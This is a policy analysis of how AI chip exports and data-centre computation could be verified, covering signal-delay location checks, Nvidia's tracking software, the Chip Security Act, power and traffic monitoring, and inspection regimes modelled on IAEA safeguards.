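Suppose an operator says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. If the chip's reply to the landmark takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km from Singapore, so it cannot be in mainland China. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, far enough to be in southern China, but it could also be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, as long as the chip's key is still secret, while a slow reply is inconclusive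 and the check has to be repeated.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Developers have demonstrated it on H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that it works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

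The reliability of location reporting is disputed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* calls location technologies potentially brittle and untested at scale. Even a supportive paper, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware would be, though it argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to deceive them for many thousands of chips. This argument is good when smugglers are the problem but weaker when a government is hiding its own activity, because a government has more laboratories, more time and often some control over the networks.

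A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A company can rent computing power in another country without importing any hardware, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes. The US Commerce Department introduced separate rules on such remote access in November 2026.

### From optional software to a legal duty

In December 2025 Nvidia said that its monitoring software was optional and that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking or kill switches. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reported that the software could estimate a chip's country from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. By early November 2026 Nvidia was requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol before they could become official partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI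 GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. It also said it would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool then covered more than 100,000 GPUs, while Nvidia says it runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud service alone. Nvidia gave no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties.

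Nvidia acted while Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop buyers from passing advanced American chips on to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

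Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a version of the bill for the House's annual defence legislation in June. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips abroad, and the mechanism need not be electronic. It can be any of the following:

- periodic audits or stocktaking at the approved site
- periodic statements by a trusted company, normally American, that it can account for all the chips
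- location checks by signal delay.

The text does not direct the department to require kill switches, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It does not apply to chips inside the United States, so it would give a verifier no information about data centres there. It also covers only whether buyers have diverted chips, not what the chips compute.

Signal checks are the cheapest option, according to a September 2026 finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million up to 2031, if Congress provides the money.

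In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the Act to the defence bill, according to unnamed people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, but it still had to vote on this package before the Act could become law.

### How much computation has it done?

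Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for these, and for memory use, data transfers and power. But Nvidia built the counters to help engineers find faults, and the operator can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a secure meter when the operator might cheat, though useful when the operator cooperates.

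Two stronger designs exist only as proposals. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which tracks how much computing the owner may still do. At 10,000 circuits with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, they would take up at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that circuits this small could also contain adequate protection against physical attack. The other design, called FlexHEG, puts a separate processor with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and passes all the chip's instructions and data through that processor. Designers could protect one enclosure more thoroughly than thousands of circuits, but nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

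Neither design has a working prototype in the literature Ansari reviewed. One estimate in that literature is 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature, or five and a half to eight years in total. Even a perfect meter would show only how much a chip had calculated, so it could not distinguish a training run from a climate simulation with the same total.

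A developer could show what the calculations were for by keeping a record that someone else can replay. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and notes which data it used next. A verifier picks one stretch of the run, repeats the training from the saved weights on the same data, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. In one version of this proposal, firmware on each chip stores a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would reveal whether the developer had later replaced the saved copies. Inspectors would examine records from a sample of chips.

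The sample could be small. If 1,000 of a cluster's 10,000 chips took part in an undeclared training run, inspectors who checked 29 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If only 100 chips took part, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance. It is harder to ensure that the records are complete and have not been falsified, and current methods for doing so are not provably secure or ready for the largest training runs.

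### Training or serving?

Cloud companies already know a good deal about their customers' jobs without reading the customers' data. They record how many chips a customer used and for how long, how the chips were connected, and how much power and network capacity they consumed. Training can produce heavy, regular traffic between servers because the chips exchange intermediate results, while traffic from serving a model depends more on when users send requests.

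Software can use such differences to classify jobs. In the test Ansari cites, a classifier identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, on data from a research computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It used power, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the chips were. Ansari rates this method as deployable with a cooperative provider, but found no systematic tests of it on jobs whose owners were trying to disguise them. Accuracy falls when a customer divides a job among several providers.

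A classifier that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a month and ten of them are training runs that it should report. If the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag nine or ten of the ten training runs and about 50 of the 990 others. Only about one alarm in six would be correct. Investigators could ask questions about all 60 or so flagged jobs, but if they had to see the code and data behind each one, about 50 customers would lose some confidentiality over jobs that didn't need to be reported.

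Network traffic is less informative by itself. Newer training methods need much less communication between chips, so light traffic does not rule out training. Ansari also expects training and serving to become harder to tell apart as developers improve models after the main training run and use more computation for each answer. The operator's own equipment counts the traffic, so the verifier would have to install a counter on the cables to get an independent figure. A counter that recorded only volume and timing would reveal less about the customer than one that read the contents.

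### Electricity and heat

Power is the easiest quantity to measure without relying on data from the chips. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 150 kilowatts on average. Large sites already have electricity meters, and a verifier could add its own where the supply enters the building.

If an operator declares 10,000 chips, and each uses 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling, the site should draw 15 megawatts at full load. If the meter shows 25 megawatts for weeks, the site has either undeclared chips or other equipment that uses a lot of power. But if the estimate of 1.5 kilowatts could be wrong by 5%, the error could hide about 500 undeclared chips, much as measurement error at a plutonium plant can hide a loss. A reading of 8 megawatts would not mean that half the chips were missing, since they might be idle.

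In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest estimating a site's computation from its energy use, but warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Power use alone also cannot show whether a site is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as weather forecasting. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would falsely indicate a training run.

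Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so infrared satellite images might reveal a large data centre. This is the only measurement discussed here that could help find an undeclared site, because all the others require someone to have enrolled the chips, allowed a meter to be installed or kept records.

### Who controls the instrument?

The IAEA's cameras stand in facilities that states control, but the agency itself checks their signatures and examines their housings. With Fleet Intelligence, the operator installs the program, the chip provides the signature, Nvidia evaluates the result, and an American government auditor may eventually see it. A verifier that relied on this service would own none of the equipment.

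The verifier could install its own instruments, such as a power meter, a traffic counter, seals on server cabinets and landmark servers. These measure from the outside, so they reveal less about the job than the operator's records do, but the operator cannot simply edit their readings. The two kinds of data are most useful together. If the operator's records show a cluster serving users by day and almost idle at night, while the verifier's meter shows full power around the clock for a month, the verifier can ask the operator to explain that specific discrepancy.

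Both kinds have to survive physical tampering. Nvidia designed the H100's security features to protect cloud customers' data, not to stop someone with physical access to the chip from attacking it. Ansari expects existing protections to be enough against most companies that want to avoid a rule, but well-equipped groups and governments could attack the hardware itself. The most advanced laboratory attacks would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. A flaw introduced during design or manufacturing would be worse because it could affect a whole production run. Ansari therefore proposes the IAEA's standard for seals, which requires tampering to leave evidence but not to be impossible.

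Better evidence about a job also tends to expose more of it. Replaying part of a training run requires the weights and the data, which may be a developer's most valuable secrets. One proposal is to replay it on a separate cluster that both sides trust. Another is to run the check inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner should be unable to read, and release only the result. Ansari says the second approach needs more research before a verifier could rely on it for AI chips.

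Routine faults would add to the verifier's work. If one in a thousand compliant chips failed its daily check because of a network problem or a late firmware update, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 100 alarms a day. Huizenga's text allows a reasonable time for repairs before a company has to report a failed check.

### What a visitor can check

Many of these doubts concern objects that an inspector can examine. In one visit, inspectors could do the following:

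- Count the chips, read their serial numbers and compare them with the operator's list, including chips in storage and chips that are switched off.
- Ask a random sample of installed chips to sign a fresh message, to confirm that the machines in the room are the ones that report.
- Inspect the seals on cabinets and on the verifier's own instruments.
- Test the power meter against a known load, and trace the cables to make sure that no supply or network line bypasses the instruments.
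- Take a few chips away for laboratory examination.

The physical count and the signatures can each detect evasion that the other would miss. According to Exame, US prosecutors allege that people diverting servers to China used replicas to deceive inspectors. A replica could not produce a genuine chip's signature, but signatures alone would miss a chip that never connects to the network. IAPS notes that a video tour costs less than a visit but is easier to stage, now that AI can generate convincing footage.

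Seals would be harder to use on cabinets of AI chips than on a reactor core, which can stay closed until the next refuelling. Technicians replace chips that fail, so they might need to open a cabinet at any time. The operator would have to log each repair and keep the removed parts until the verifier's next visit, or the verifier would have to recount the chips in that cabinet.

Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector who finds every chip present and every seal intact in June still has no direct evidence of what the chips computed in April. If trustworthy records exist, the visit can test whether the instruments that produced them were sound.

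## Would such reports justify fewer visits to AI data centres?

When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, international proposals for controlling AI hardware were still concepts or in early negotiation, and no agreement set a schedule of data centre inspections that could be relaxed. The European Union's AI Act, the voluntary British scheme and an American executive order revoked in January 2025 offered little to build on, because they all relied on developers' own figures for the computation they had used, with no independent technical check. The IAEA's exchange of fewer inspections for broader information can therefore be tested only against proposals for AI.

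### What the proposals ask for

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapted methods that states had already accepted for nuclear weapons and material. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Governments would declare the location and serial number of every leading AI chip. Inspectors would come on random dates at short notice and ask to see randomly chosen chips, and cameras would monitor the site between visits. An operator might claim that a missing chip had just been shipped out, so each site would have to keep its chips for a minimum period after they arrived. Baker meant to show that such a system could be built, not to recommend it as policy.

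In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) gives continuous data a larger role. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive detailed, anonymised usage reports, and inspectors would later check the reports against what they found on site. In one version, the auditor would send mathematical challenges to random chips, and a late answer may mean that the chip is being used for an unreported training run. Only countries that complied with the safeguards of an International AI Agency could import the most advanced chips.

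The most detailed text is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the early development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

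| Proposal | Data from declared sites | Visits | Search for undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Chip registers, cameras | Random, at short notice | Chip factories, purchases, satellites, challenge inspections |
| Belfield | Continuous usage reports | Inspections that check the reports | Chip register, export limits |
| Wasil and colleagues | Activity logs and automatic signals from chips | Periodic, permanent, or after a signal | Customs and bank records, satellites, insiders |
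| Scher and colleagues | Cameras, power, heat and network measurements | Inspectors on site until remote methods mature | Intelligence, police, chip factories, challenge inspections |

A challenge inspection is a visit to a place that another government suspects. Wasil and colleagues suggest that automatic signals from chips could also prompt visits to places where the data points to a problem.

Scher and colleagues come closest to explicitly trading visits for data. They think chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be switched off. Once the technology matured, remote monitoring could replace the inspectors. Drawing on an earlier study, they estimate that developing chips secure enough for this would take two to five years, and that refitting existing chips would take another one to two years if the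 verifier already knows where they are. Better instruments at a site would then replace inspectors at the same site, whereas the IAEA gave up reactor visits because it had found no sign of a hidden plant elsewhere.

### Two steps or two routes

Diverted spent fuel is no use for a weapon until someone reprocesses it, but most misuse of AI chips requires no comparable processing. A declared cluster can carry out a forbidden training run in place, and an undeclared cluster can do the same without taking anything from a declared site.

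Suppose a verifier would fail to detect misuse at a declared site 30% of the time and a hidden facility 40% of the time. If the state needs both to cheat, as with spent fuel, it evades detection 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4), assuming the two failures are independent. If it needs only one, it can choose the hidden facility and evade detection 40% of the time.

Suppose better intelligence lowers the second figure to 5%, and the verifier responds by visiting declared sites less often, which raises the first figure to 60%. The state's chance of success falls from 12% to 3% on the spent-fuel route, but rises from 40% to 60% with AI chips, because the state uses its declared cluster. Evidence that a country has no hidden data centres is valuable, but it cannot make up for weaker checks on what the declared ones compute.

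Removed chips are the exception, because a government that takes chips from a declared site has to install them somewhere else, with power, cooling and network equipment, before it can use them. This is a two-step route like the one for spent fuel. If the verifier had good evidence that no such place existed, detecting missing chips would be less urgent, and inspectors could count chips less often.

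The nuclear argument therefore supports fewer visits to count chips, but not fewer checks on how the chips are used. Savings on those checks would have to come from better information about the site itself, as they did at the plutonium plants in Tokai.

A clean finding about one country would also cover less for AI chips than it does for nuclear material, because companies can rent chips abroad. Scher and colleagues anticipate that a company in one country might hire an employee in another to operate chips in a third. Their draft would hold each of the three governments responsible for its part, but a verifier would have to evaluate all three countries to see the whole project.

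### How much warning would there be?

Turning spent fuel into weapon parts takes an estimated one to three months, but an operator who wants to misuse a cluster only has to load different code and data, which staff could prepare in advance. Most of the warning time would therefore come from how long the training run takes.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, running at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic, would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The table extends this calculation to larger clusters and to a limit of 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield describes as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny.

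| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 20,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

The times would be longer if very large clusters work less efficiently than small ones, and shorter with newer chips, but the choice of limit matters more than anything else in the table. Under the stricter limit, a site with 20,000 chips could finish a forbidden run overnight, but under the looser one it would need about two months, the same as the conversion time in the spent-fuel example.

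Suppose the run starts at a random time and inspectors recognise it whenever they visit during it. If the run lasts 14 hours, the next visit comes after it has ended 98% of the time with monthly visits and 99.8% of the time with annual ones. Moving from monthly to annual visits would therefore lose almost no warning. If the run lasts 58 days, monthly visits always catch it before it ends, but annual visits come too late 84% of the time. Under the looser limit, then, frequent visits are an effective safeguard, and the verifier should give them up only for data that it trusts about as much.

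The strongest argument for telemetry is that only inspectors permanently on site or instruments that run continuously can detect a 14-hour run while it is happening. Nuclear safeguards could allow three months between checks of a fuel pond, but a verifier enforcing the stricter limit could not allow even one day between checks of a data centre.

Continuous monitoring would also require a fast response. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If an alarm came an hour into a 14-hour run, inspectors still abroad would arrive after the run had ended, and the operator could already have copied the finished model to another country. The draft therefore lists remote deactivation as a possible method, which would let the treaty's governing council disable chips if it could not verify compliance.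 Governments would then have to accept that a foreign official could switch off a data centre.

A verifier could instead lengthen the warning time by adding a physical step. The draft would let the treaty's technical staff limit the speed of the connections between chips, so that a cluster could serve a model but could not efficiently train one with 2025 methods. To cheat, the operator would first have to replace the cables, and cameras could record the work. If the replacement took two weeks, the warning time at a site with 20,000 chips would rise from 14 hours to nearly 15 days.

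The protection would weaken as developers found training methods that need less communication. Scher and colleagues would ban research on such methods, which shows how much their system depends on present technology. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could use about 1,100 chips for work that now takes 10,000. To prevent the same capability, the verifier would have to lower its limit at the same rate, and the warning time for each cluster would shrink with it.

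### What could reveal an undeclared cluster?

Baker notes that inspectors found uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran, in part because other governments had told the agency where to look. A finished computation leaves no similar residue, so the verifier would have to find the chips, the electricity they use or the people who work with them.

| Evidence | What it might reveal | How a state could hide it |
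|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | More chips made than declared | Secret factories, false scrap records, older chips |
| Customs and bank records | Large purchases of chips or cooling equipment | Domestic production, shell companies |
| Electricity use | A large load with no declared purpose | A site inside a power station |
| Satellite and infrared images | Construction, cooling units, heat | Underground halls, heat released into a lake or the sea |
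| Whistleblowers | The purpose of a secret site | Small teams, strict secrecy |
| Intelligence services | Sites that other methods miss | Counter-intelligence |

The methods support each other. Wasil and colleagues suggest, for example, that customs records could help explain an unusual electricity load, and that inspectors could visit a building that an employee had named. Most of the evasion techniques in the table come from their list. Wasil and colleagues do not estimate how often any method would succeed, and they call for exercises in which one team tries to hide a data centre and another tries to find it.

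Production records are the most promising evidence and have no close nuclear equivalent. Uranium is mined in many countries, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three firms dominate production of the special memory that AI chips need. Belfield compares this with the equipment that nuclear exporters control, where each item has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Inspectors at a few factories could count new chips before anyone could hide them. Baker would add instruments on the production machines and permanent checks at the factory gates.

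Chips are also separate objects with serial numbers, so records should match the physical count exactly, as they do for fuel assemblies. The difficulty comes when chips are scrapped. A country that has a million chips and replaces 5% of them each year scraps 50,000 a year. If 1 in 50 of those scrapping records were false, the country could divert 1,000 working chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

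Factory records cannot account for chips sold before the records began. The draft gives governments 120 days to find their existing clusters, using sales records, police powers and interviews with technicians who build data centres. As production grows, a new register might cover nearly all computing power within a few years, but the danger depends on the number of chips outside it, not their share of the total. China's domestic chip industry is another gap unless it also admits inspectors.

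Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are judgements, not test results. Together with the table of run times, they suggest that a broader conclusion for AI would be much more credible under a limit of 10²⁶ operations than under one of 10²⁴. A government would need about 10,000 H100 chips to reach 10²⁶ within four months, and that many would be hard to hide, but it could reach 10²⁴ in twelve days with 1,000.

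Nuclear history gives a reason for caution about relying on intelligence services. Specialists say the negotiators of the first comprehensive agreements gave the IAEA little ability to look for secret facilities partly because they expected intelligence services to find them. Iraq's secret programme proved them wrong. Baker found no known major failure in states with the Additional Protocol, but described the protocol as nearly untested against secret weapon programmes, because almost no government is known to have attempted one while under it. Methods for finding hidden data centres have even less of a track record.

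### Fifty declared sites

In a hypothetical agreement, a group of states declares 50 data centres with 20,000 H100 chips each, a million chips in total, and bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The verifier has its own power meters, traffic counters and cameras at every site. At first the instruments store their data, and a team of four visits each site for three days a month to read them, inspect the seals and check a sample of chips. This takes 600 visits and 7,200 person-days a year.

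The verifier then connects the instruments to its headquarters. Each site still gets one full check a year, plus an average of two random visits. Faults and unexplained readings lead to two more visits per site.

| | Monthly visits | Continuous data and random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visits a year | 600 | 50 |
| Random visits a year | 0 | 100 |
| Visits after faults or alarms | 0 | 100 |
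| Person-days on site | 7,200 | 3,000 |
| Person-days watching the data | 0 | 2,190 |
| Total person-days | 7,200 | 5,190 |

Visits fall by 58%, but total work falls by only 28%, because two people have to watch the data at all hours. The saving also depends on reliable instruments. If each site needed nine follow-up visits a year instead of two, the verifier would be back to 600 visits. To keep the saving, staff would also have to resolve nearly all false alarms from the chips' daily identity checks without travelling.

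Detection changes in both directions. Suppose the instruments reveal a forbidden run 80% of the time, whether staff read them live or later.

| What the state does | Monthly visits | Continuous data and random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out a 14-hour forbidden run | 80% chance of detection, up to a month later | 80% chance of detection, during the run |
| Removes 1,000 chips from one site | Found by the next monthly sample | Noticed when the chips stop answering, then confirmed by a visit |
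| Feeds false readings to the instruments | Found within a month | 15% chance within a month, 63% within six months |
| Builds a cluster of 1,000 chips elsewhere | Not detected | Not detected |

For the first two kinds of cheating, continuous data is clearly better. Sampling also works well for removed chips, because they are easy to count. If 1,000 of a site's 20,000 chips are missing, inspectors who ask to see 59 at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. A state that instead took 100 chips from each of ten such sites would face the same overall chance of detection if inspectors asked to see 59 chips at each site.

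The main loss is in how quickly inspectors would detect tampering. The table assumes that they always recognise it when they visit, but under the new arrangement they may not visit a site for months. A site that sent false readings for one month could finish about fifty forbidden runs in that time. The verifier would need about 420 random visits a year, instead of 100, to have an even chance of exposing tampering within a month. That would bring the total to about 570 visits a year, almost as many as before.

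Better instruments could reduce the loss more cheaply than extra visits. If the power meter, the traffic counter and the chips' own reports used separate equipment and separate keys, the operator would have to falsify all three consistently. Until someone tests this combination against a determined government, the verifier cannot reliably estimate how many visits it could replace.

Short failures matter too, because an instrument that worked 99.9% of the time would still miss almost nine hours a year, nearly two thirds of the time needed for a forbidden run. Operators could also cause a failure when it suited them. Inspectors can make up for such a gap at a fuel pond by recounting the fuel, but recounting chips would not show what they had computed. The verifier would need a stricter rule, for example that a cluster must shut down within an hour of losing its monitoring and stay off until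 inspectors have examined it. The draft treaty has a similar provision for chips whose use nobody can verify.

None of this affects the undeclared cluster. It holds one chip for every thousand at the declared sites and draws about 1.5 megawatts, again assuming 1.5 kilowatts a chip. It could finish a forbidden run every 12 days while all 50 declared sites passed every check. The 2,010 person-days saved could be enough for about nine analysts to look for it, if each works 220 days a year. This search might be the best reason to make the trade, but nobody knows how likely nine analysts would be to find the cluster.

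Baker counted about 2,900 IAEA field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and estimated that there were between 100 and 1,000 large data centres worldwide, only some of which would hold leading AI chips. Monthly visits to 50 sites would come to 600 a year, about a fifth of the IAEA's total. The cost of visits is therefore a weaker reason for replacing them than it was in the nuclear case. Baker's estimates are rough and predate the recent growth in data centres, and the comparison could change if a treaty covered many small sites.

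### Who would have to trust whom?

Remote monitoring at a nuclear plant requires the state to trust the IAEA with some commercial information, and other governments to trust the IAEA's conclusions. An AI agreement built on chip reports would also require governments to trust the chip makers. China would have to accept signatures that depend on Nvidia's keys, and the United States would have to accept reports from Chinese chips. Each could suspect the other of ordering its manufacturers to build in a secret way to falsify the reports.

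Scher and colleagues assume that neither country would trust the other or rely on a common agency alone. Inspectors from both would have to approve each larger training run, and both governments would keep using their own intelligence services. The agency would coordinate the work and tell both governments what it learned about declared runs. Developers would have to show the agency's staff all their training code and data under supervision, although inspectors could not take data away. This is more intrusive than anything the IAEA requires in exchange for fewer inspections, because its inspectors can check nuclear material without needing to know how to make a better reactor.

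Russia's complaint that IAEA officials could favour some governments might apply more strongly to AI inspections. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, would initially be the only members of the governing council. The council would approve challenge inspections and could veto the technical staff's decisions. It could admit other members, but countries outside it would receive American and Chinese inspectors without an equal say in the rules.

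The draft also allows different methods at different sites. A sensitive facility, such as a military data centre, might have more automatic monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less often. This would make the treaty easier for governments with such facilities to accept, but it would reduce visits at the sites rivals are most likely to worry about. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might see this as unfair. Data would replace visits at those sites because the owner wanted secrecy, even if the data was no more reliable than elsewhere.

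Belfield's plan would divide countries differently. The United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in a joint project, while other countries would have to meet the agency's safeguards before importing advanced chips. Governments outside the project might say that inspections protected its lead. Non-nuclear-weapon states had a similar fear about their nuclear industries in the 1960s. According to Baker, the nuclear-weapon states eased it by volunteering their own commercial plants for IAEA safeguards. The leading AI countries could likewise volunteer their own data centres for the same monitoring.

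If visits could be reduced only when no hidden clusters had been found, intelligence would matter more and disputes over it would be harder to settle. Much of the evidence would come from American and Chinese intelligence agencies, each reporting on the other's country and on third countries. A government accused of hiding 1,000 chips at an unnamed location might continue to face frequent inspections because it could neither examine nor disprove the claim.

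Baker recommends starting with a limited system that states can strengthen later. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and governments accepted more intrusive checks as they gained experience. Changes the IAEA could adopt by majority vote came years sooner than those each country's legislature had to ratify. An AI agreement that began with frequent visits could therefore specify in its original text what evidence would allow fewer visits and what would make them frequent again.
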